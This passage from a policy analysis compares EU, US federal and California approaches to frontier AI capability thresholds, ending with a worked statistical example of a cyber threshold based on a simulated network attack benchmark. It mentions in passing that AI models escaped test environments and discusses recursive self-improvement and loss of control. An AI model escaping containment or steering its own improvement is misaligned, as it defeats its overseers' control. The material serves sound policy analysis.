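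So far the Commission has preferred talks to formal enforcement. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The document describes no formal proceedings against a model developer. The Commission did open an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, but under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

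The office has also added sources of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees could use the channel to report, for instance, that a company had moved a tier to fit a test result.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

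The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 51 and 55 unchanged but amends Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of a board of member states, and publish its assessment. If the code's tiers proved too weak in practice, that assessment would be the natural place for the Commission to say so.

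The amendments also let the AI Office enter business premises, examine records and question staff. These powers apply to AI systems, including many that a developer builds on its own model, but not to the model duties in Article 55. The office may therefore have stronger powers to inspect a chatbot than to inspect how its developer assessed the underlying model.

### Does EU law require adequate safety?

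Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks of frontier AI adequately. ARI was arguing for an American federal law, and its claim is a fair description of the state laws, but as a statement about all existing law it overlooks Article 55.

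That article explicitly requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but it does not use the word "adequate" for the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The better reading is that mitigation must be adequate too. A company's lawyer could argue that any reduction in risk satisfies the duty, but then a single crude filter would be enough, and the duty would require almost nothing. The Commission's power to demand more safeguards, or a recall, would also be strange if it made no legal difference how much risk remained. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind it.

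ARI's underlying complaint about developers setting standards alone is stronger. In the EU, the developer still proposes what counts as adequate. The AI Office can dispute that proposal, but EU law sets no official figure that the office could hold the developer to.

### Objections to the EU's approach

Anterola and colleagues warn that when thresholds are not comparable, a company with a weak one can claim to be as safe as its stricter rivals, who then face pressure to relax theirs. They propose a common minimum with a shared method of measurement, which companies could exceed. Under the code, the AI Office could counter this pressure because it sees every signatory's full framework and can press the weakest towards the best, which is an advantage over California. But the public sees at most a summary, and outsiders cannot tell whether the office is pressing companies to improve.

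Critics also say that European standards arrive late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators acknowledged that delayed standards had made the rules for high-risk systems more burdensome than expected, and they postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for models avoided a similar delay because drafters finished the code in about nine months. The code also refers throughout to the "state of the art", so its requirements can become stricter without a change to the text, but this makes them somewhat less certain.

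Companies also object to the burden, and the US government accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. The safety chapter requires a lot of paperwork, including a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless an exception applies. But it applies to only a few developers, and it reduces the work for smaller companies and for models no riskier than one already assessed. This last reduction needs watching, because a model released before the code was published can serve as the safe comparison without having gone through the code's assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

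The most important objection for thresholds concerns staffing, because the AI Office must understand a developer's tests well enough to reject its tiers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

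## Bills that would let government set the threshold

In the European Union, developers propose their own thresholds and the AI Office can object. Several American bills would take that choice away from developers. The older bills put a general limit in the statute and left courts to apply it. Most current bills would have a regulator set requirements, approve releases or order a developer to stop. As of December 9, 2026, neither approach had become law in the United States.

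### Two bans that did not become law

The first draft of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, set a capability threshold in the text of the bill in early 2024. It defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. Developers could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties if they could reasonably rule out that a model had such a capability or would come close to having one. They would decide this before training the model, when they had the least evidence.

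Legislators removed the exemption in June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Under the general standard in the final bill, which the California Legislature passed, a developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also required developers, before training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The state could therefore have sued a developer for breaking its own protocol, or for releasing a model that was too dangerous even if the protocol allowed the release.

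Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Kiowa County Press quotes his objection that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He also wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", and he worried about the bill's effect on innovation.

His first two objections are about which models the bill covered, and they don't show that a ban on unreasonable risk is a bad idea. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. He had a point about small models. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so the bill could never have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. A capability threshold like the one in the first draft would have answered this objection better, if it had applied to models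 of any size and someone other than the developer had judged whether a model met it.

The innovation objection is more about the standard itself, because a cautious company unsure what a court would call "unreasonable" might have held back a harmless model.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, California had followed its veto by enacting SB 53, which contains no such ban. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought New York's law close to California's. The main argument for the change was consistency. Companies wanted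 one set of rules, and Hochul presented the result as a shared benchmark.

Felix Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California state law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

### A federal evaluation that cannot stop a release

The federal proposals differ most in who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would leave that decision with the developer. It proposes that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, would assess each model's capabilities and safeguards. CAISI would recommend improvements but have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would then publish the findings and explain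 how it responded.

OpenAI writes in the same document that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Under its plan, however, government would measure the danger and each company would decide how much was acceptable. Developers would have to explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed", a phrase as open to argument as those in the companies' own frameworks.

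The plan would still improve the evidence. If CAISI found that Birch's model could take control of five of ten test networks and recommended an outside test of its filters, Birch would no longer be the only source of information about its model. Birch could ignore the recommendation, but it would have to do so publicly. However, if CAISI missed the statutory deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty, so underfunding CAISI would weaken the check even if the law stayed in place.

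The blueprint, a company's proposal rather than a bill, appeared on June 2, 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

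### The FRONTIER Act's three rulemakings

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July 2026 version would give this official 180 days to write rules on each of three subjects:

- minimum requirements for developers' frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers;
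- criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial and when a change to a framework is material.

The rules on changes would settle questions that California leaves partly to the companies, such as whether Google's update to Deep Think required a new report.

The rules on frameworks matter most for thresholds, but "minimum requirements" can mean two things. The Under Secretary could require every framework to name a cyber test and a result that counts as crossing the threshold. Birch would then have to replace "significant uplift" with a number, but it could still choose eight networks out of ten. Alternatively, the Under Secretary could cap the number that developers may choose. The summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests that the bill's sponsors intended the first meaning. Hashim, Irwin and Ford likewise report that the revised bill sets no binding federal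 safety standards.

The July version would leave it mainly to the verifiers to judge how much risk is acceptable. They would assess whether any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

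As a condition for release, this amounts to

B > p × H

where B is the model's expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model should bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose that a $50 million filter would halve the probability of a catastrophe. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, a hundred times its cost, yet the model passes without it. American negligence law often asks a better question, which is whether a further precaution would cost less than the harm it should prevent. A drafter who wants to keep the bill's approach could add that question to the definition.

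The formula also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, although the developer and its customers receive much of the benefit and the public bears most of the risk. It also requires an estimate of p, which nobody can yet make reliably. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without either making an error a regulator could prove.

The bill's coverage rule is another problem. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, would allow the figure to be raised or lowered as algorithms improve, or add benchmarks so that a model could be covered because of its capabilities. He also notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion on AI without yet having enough revenue for the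 top tier.

The bill gives government one direct power over a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The "imminent" risk standard is for emergencies and would be hard to apply to a model like Birch's before anyone had planned an attack with it.

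### A federal minimum that can only become stricter

ARI, the advocacy group that wants federal law to require adequate safety practices, would give the regulator much more control over the content of frameworks. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would have the statute list five areas that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. A regulator could add areas but not remove them. Developers would have to express their thresholds "in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", which would rule out Birch's original wording.

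Developers would first file their frameworks. The regulator would then set minimum standards for all of them and revise those standards on a fixed cycle, using the companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and inspection results. If Alder had shown that a limit of three networks was workable, the regulator could make three the maximum, and Birch would have to lower its own limit. ARI insists that the regulator should not simply average what companies already do. That matters because even the best existing frameworks are weak on risk analysis.

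Once the regulator has set a level of safety, later standards could not fall below it. This would stop companies from weakening commitments when competition increases, but it could also preserve mistakes, such as the three-month testing schedule that Anthropic later abandoned. To avoid this, ARI would let technical requirements relax as the science improves, as long as the public keeps at least the same safety margin. But the regulator would need a common measure of risk to show that a thorough test every six months is as protective as a hasty one every three. Without one, it would have to defend its judgement against critics who could call the less frequent schedule an obvious weakening.

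The rule could also affect what companies reveal, because if one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it from everyone. A company that can afford the safeguard more easily than its rivals would welcome this, while one that isn't sure it can maintain the safeguard would have a reason not to disclose it.

If the government and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. Uncertainty would count against the developer, as it does under an approval law. Senior officials could also order an immediate halt for dangers the standards had not anticipated, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

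### Approval and limits on the pace of development

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow regulator would therefore delay the release, whereas under OpenAI's plan the model could be released anyway. This would give developers a strong interest in a well-staffed agency. But an approval law still needs a criterion, so for a drafter, specifying what the regulator must find before it approves or refuses a model is as important as requiring developers to apply.

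The SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits would restrict how much more capable each model can be than the last, instead of setting a level that no model may pass. They could help when evaluators don't know which level is dangerous, because smaller steps give evaluators more chances to notice it. Evaluators would still need to measure the size of each step, which could be contentious, as Anthropic's difficulties with its threshold for doubled AI progress suggest. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

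### Control without published criteria

The federal government already influences releases without any of these bills. The White House's June 2026 arrangement with developers was voluntary, yet in August ARI wrote that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was campaigning for a statute and named neither the models nor the officials' reasons, so its statement is weak evidence about any particular release. The current bills would replace the form of government control that ARI describes.

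Suppose officials let Birch release a model but asked Alder to hold back an equally dangerous one. Alder would not know whether to strengthen its filters, restrict its customers or run another test. It could not show that the officials had treated it unfairly, because there would be no criterion for comparing the two decisions. The public could not tell whether the officials had acted on evidence of danger or for an unrelated reason. The next administration could abandon the practice without repealing anything.

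Informal control is faster. Officials can react to a danger that no rule describes, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply the same day. The FRONTIER Act would keep some of this flexibility by allowing emergency orders, but it would require a written finding. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Alder received one, it would at least learn what it had to change.

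### California's recommendations and AB 1

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom changed his position on several of its main ideas. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI models escaped from test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safety laws. The recommendations followed on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The announcement does not give a capability or test result at which the standards would apply.

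On December 7, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced bills based on the recommendations. The more conventional of the two main bills is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it would lower the compute threshold for a covered model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. A developer's framework would then have to address a model's ability to speed up AI research even if that model could not itself help anyone kill 50 people.

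*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes a bill that would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The bill thus specifies when the duty begins, which many frameworks do not. The strictest requirements, including evaluators assigned by the state, would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. This spending threshold can cover a company that has no revenue yet, unlike SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

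According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a California bill would require developers to "assess and address" severe threats. This duty has the same weakness as the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk, since neither states how much danger may remain. The bill's strongest protection against this is probably the power of California's Office of Emergency Services to order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A drafter should look closely at what the office would have to find before issuing such an order, because that finding would serve as the state's own threshold, whatever the developer's framework said.

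### SB 27: limits that need no capability test

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how the largest developers use their computing power and newest models. Unusually, the limits would apply without any finding that a model is dangerous. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027. Both would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

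The first limit is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier research and development. The second is a waiting period after the developer last changed a model's weights. During that period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

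These limits would be easier to enforce than most capability thresholds. If the waiting period were three months and a developer last changed its model on March 1, the state would only need to prove that date and show that the model did frontier research before June 1. It would not need to measure uplift or estimate the probability of a disaster. But the limits would also restrict harmless research.

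Because the cap limits research to a share of a developer's computing power, a developer could comply without cutting research by adding computing power for other uses. Suppose the cap is 40 percent and a developer uses 60 units for research and 40 for everything else. It could move 20 units out of research, or it could keep all 60 and add 50 units for customers, since 60 is 40 percent of 150. Companies with large consumer businesses could therefore do more research than specialised laboratories with the same safety record. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites, supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about limiting a fraction of computing power.

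Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms more persuasive. They worry most that both limits cover only models above 10^25 operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a newly trained model below that figure could be better at research than a larger one that had finished a waiting period of several months. They would remove or revise the exemption for models below the figure. They also point out that each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and that a startup could use a large developer's newest model for research and pass the results back.

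The Office of Emergency Services would later take over much of the limit-setting. From July 2027, it could slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of computing power on safety. It would review the cap and the waiting period every three months, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that new limits would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. These requirements would give the office's decisions a reasoned public basis, but the office would have to do this work four times a year in a field where it has little experience.

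The April date will be difficult to meet. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027. Bills there usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that a faster start normally needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the budget. Newsom will also have left office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto any bill.

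On the same day, other senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A complete ban would avoid having to choose a percentage, but it would need a definition that distinguishes self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | How the limit changes | Status on December 9, 2026 |
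|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a federal evaluation | The developer revises its framework | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, subject to federal requirements and a verifier's judgement | New rules; the compute figure can only rise | In two House committees; Trahan has put forward a revised version |
| ARI's plan | A federal regulator | Fixed review cycle; safety margins cannot fall | Advocacy group's proposal |
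| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, which approves releases | Through the regulator's decisions | Proposed, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator, which can limit capability growth | Through the regulator's decisions | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| AB 1 | The developer, subject to state emergency orders | Framework revisions and state orders | Introduced December 7 |
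| SB 27 | The legislature first, then the Office of Emergency Services | Review every three months | Introduced December 7, with key figures blank |

The federal bills have little time left. Any that have not passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Statute or regulator

King argues that technical criteria should be kept out of statutes. He says that figures that suit today's models will become misguided or irrelevant, and that law may eventually need to regulate something other than the model, such as how customers modify and deploy it. He prefers to let expert verifiers judge each developer's practices, with the government licensing the verifiers and intervening in emergencies.

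California has already had the kind of problem King describes. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That probably explains why a state official thought the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported, although Bauer-Kahan's office calls the question unclear. AB 1 would change the definition, but by then the state will have had a rule that missed the most prominent incident of the act's first year for many months. A regulator with power to amend the definition could have acted sooner.

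But delegation also causes delays. If a 180-day rulemaking had begun on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule would have been due in early August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Agencies also miss deadlines, and a new agency would have to hire experts before it could write good rules. King notes that an earlier federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but he does not think the FRONTIER Act needs to include the centre's charter.

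A regulator may also set a lenient threshold. It will hear more often from the companies it regulates than from the public, and an administration that opposes regulation can appoint someone who shares its view. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse by letting the official raise the compute figure, which would release developers from the law, but not lower it to cover new ones. ARI's fixed list of risks is a sensible precaution because even an unwilling regulator would have to address cyberattacks and biological weapons.

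Competition strengthens the case for some common limit, whoever sets it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters at the launch of SB 27 that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". Anthropic gives a similar reason for not following its own recommendations unilaterally. Some companies now ask for legal limits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in December that "governments will need to define the safe frontier for AI development in law", according to Newsweek, and Microsoft calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities in a white paper.

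People also disagree about how much harm a bad limit would do. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that waiting is the greater danger. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his description of the bill and still oppose the bill.

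A legislature doesn't have to choose one body for every decision. It can decide for itself which dangers a threshold must cover, who judges the result and what happens if the regulator does nothing, since none of that depends on the latest test. The regulator can choose the test and the score, which do. For example:

> *Illustration.* The regulator shall publish a test and a limit for cyber capability within 180 days and review both every six months. It may replace the test at any time, but it may adopt a less protective limit only if it publishes evidence that the change will not increase the risk to the public. Until the first limit takes effect, each developer shall comply with its own threshold as it stood on the day this Act was introduced.

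The last sentence prevents a gap while the regulator works, and the reference to the day of introduction stops developers from loosening their thresholds while the bill is pending. But the sentence would hold Alder to its limit of three networks and Birch only to "significant uplift", so Birch would benefit from every month of delay. The legislature could reduce that advantage by barring a developer from releasing new models in the meantime unless its threshold names a test and a result.

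## Drafting a cyber threshold: a worked example

A regulator that has to publish a cyber test and a limit can start from a test that already exists. Anterola and colleagues propose one as a common minimum for all developers, in place of company wording such as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets". Under their proposal, a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. A first attempt at a clause might read:

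> *Illustration, first draft.* A developer shall apply enhanced safeguards to any model that can complete the simulated network attack known as The Last Ones.

This draft names a test, which none of the companies' thresholds do. But "can complete" could mean succeeding once in ten attempts or nine times in ten, and the draft does not define "enhanced" or specify how much computing power the model may use.

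### The test and its results

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test called The Last Ones (TLO). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack that runs from first exploration of a network to full takeover. AISI estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines and no active defenders. The model starts with access to it and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

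Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that was relevant to real attacks and that models had not yet mastered. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already solved about 93 percent of it. They collected these results for TLO:

| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
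| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No model completed the attack until April 2026, when two did. Anterola and colleagues treat a first completion as a qualitative change, and therefore as a natural place to set a common threshold.

Completing TLO is a lower threshold than the OpenAI wording it would replace. AISI calls TLO's network "small, weakly defended", so a model that completes it has not shown that it can attack reasonably hardened targets. A legislature can still choose the lower threshold, but should not present it as a translation of OpenAI's.

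The two April releases also show what a common threshold would change. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and opened a vetted-access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's results triggered nothing in its policy. Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's response a functioning threshold commitment. That description is generous, because OpenAI's threshold named neither TLO nor a score, and Anthropic chose to release its model to far fewer people even without a threshold. A common threshold would have required both companies to act in the same month, regardless of their own policies.

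The gap between the two models' scores is only weak evidence that their capabilities differ. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least as large as six against two would appear by chance about one time in six. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had pointed to a range of other cyber benchmarks on which the models scored about the same.

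### What the clause has to fix

If a clause identifies a model only by name, a developer can submit one checkpoint (a version saved during development) for testing and release a stronger one under the same name. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed TLO in 3 of 10 attempts. It then tested a newer checkpoint with the same name, which completed TLO in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

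**The computing budget.** Models read and write text in units called tokens, and a model allowed more tokens can work on the attack for longer. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. They would therefore fix the budget at 100 million. Budgets are easily mixed, however. Their own table lists 15 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 under a 100-million-token heading, but AISI ran only five of them beyond 10 million.

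A fixed token budget will also go out of date, because attackers pay in money and token prices vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could give the DeepSeek model about 70 times as many tokens. A regulator could instead state the budget in dollars and convert it into tokens for each model.

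**The agent program.** A language model needs an agent program to run commands and keep track of a long task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the TLO setup as a standard agent with common security tools. The program condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can continue on long runs. The same model might get further with a better program, so two testers using different programs could reach different legal conclusions about it.

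The clause must set the number of runs, because a developer that can choose the number can stop before the model succeeds. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of failing five runs in a row. The clause must also specify how to treat a run that breaks down, because a tester who could discard runs after seeing how they were going could influence the result.

The clause has to identify the version of the test, because even a small change to the network could make one of the 32 steps easier or harder.

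### A confidence bound that adds nothing

Anterola and colleagues did not want the trigger to depend on one lucky run, so they proposed that it fire when the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the completion rate exceeds zero. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced an observed number of successes. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the lower bound is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.

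For one success in ten runs, the lower bound *L* solves

1 − (1 − *L*)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *L* = 0.25 percent. That is above zero, so the trigger fires. It always will after a single success, however many runs there are, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed at all. The proposed rule is therefore the same as "one completion is enough", and the bound gives no protection against a lucky run.

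A legislature that wants such protection has to compare the bound with a figure above zero. The next table uses 5 percent.

| Result | Lower bound | Above zero? | Above 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 of 10 | 0.25% | Yes | No |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 26% | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5.5 shows how much depends on this choice, because a single completed run would have decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model completed TLO in 2 of 10 runs, which would leave it below a 5 percent bar. AISI later gave its score as 3 of 10, which would put it above the bar.

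The other model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed TLO in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It would need stronger safeguards under the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, but not under a 5 percent bar. Moonshot later published the model's weights.

A threshold could reasonably treat a single completion as decisive. Unless the test was faulty, one completion proves that the model can complete the task, and an attacker with many targets may need only one success. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Anterola and colleagues add that a line between zero completions and one is harder to dispute than a figure like 5 percent, which someone would have to defend. But their rule also implies such a figure,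 because the number of runs determines how high a model's success rate must be before the test is likely to record a completion.

### What ten failures prove

The opposite error is to treat ten failures as proof that a model is safe. A model with a true completion rate of *p* will fail *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is about 26 percent, the model still has a 5 percent chance of failing all ten runs. So after a score of 0 of 10, a tester cannot rule out a completion rate of 25 percent at one-sided 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent at the same confidence requires 59 failures in a row.

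| True completion rate | Chance of at least one completion in 10 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost certain |

The average number of steps completed is some further evidence. A model that gets stuck around step 11 every time is unlikely to have a true completion rate of 26 percent, but one that regularly reaches step 30 might.

At $85 a run, testing a model 59 times would cost about $5,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent would take 299 runs and cost about $25,000. Ten runs were reasonable for AISI's research, but there is little reason for a law to require so few.

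With 59 runs, a legislature could require safeguards after any completion, which makes the developer bear the uncertainty. Or it could require them only when the lower bound exceeds 5 percent, which takes eight completions and makes the public bear it. A model with one to seven completions would need safeguards only under the first rule. That rule is better for a trigger that calls for filters and monitoring, because a developer can remove these if later tests show they were unnecessary, but no one can undo an attack they would have prevented.

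### From a test score to expected harm

A completion rate does not show how much damage a model would do, which is what Google DeepMind's threshold depends on. To connect the two, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm that AI adds each year. For each type of attack, they calculate

added harm = extra attempts × probability of success × harm per success

For ransomware and similar takeovers of large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more (10 percent) with it. They take the probability of success from Mythos Preview's TLO score, 60 percent, and assume that each success costs $4 million. The result is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for ten types of attack is $67.9 billion for a model like Mythos Preview with unrestricted public access.

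Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of these inputs are guesses. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that total among the ten types of attack, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and costs that add up to it. They also choose the share of attempts that AI would add. The TLO score is measured, but on an undefended network. When they instead multiply estimated chances of success for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4 percent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion, a sevenfold difference that they leave unresolved.

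The estimate also omits potentially large harms and benefits. It counts only new attempts. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts also rose, from the assumed 50 percent to 60 percent, that would add another $20 billion. The estimate also assumes that AI provides no benefit to defenders.

Even if every input were right, the formula would not justify a trigger based on TLO. The estimated harm is $67.9 billion at 6 completions in 10, $55.9 billion at 2 in 10, and $49.9 billion at none. Most of the total comes from phishing, simple malware, fraud and ransomware against small firms. TLO does not measure how much a model helps with these, and the calculation assumes the same harm from them whatever the score. Anterola and colleagues accept that their trigger does not rest on the dollar figures. A legislature should therefore defend a TLO trigger as a sign of a new ability to attack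 networks, without claiming that models below it do little harm.

### Why release conditions change the answer

The formula is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm by 1 for unrestricted public access and by a higher or lower number for other release conditions.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
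| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Near zero | Under $0.01 billion |

These multipliers are also unsourced guesses. The multiplier for vetted customers is a range because it depends on the kind of attacker. A novice will rarely pass an identity check, but a government agency can pose as a legitimate company.

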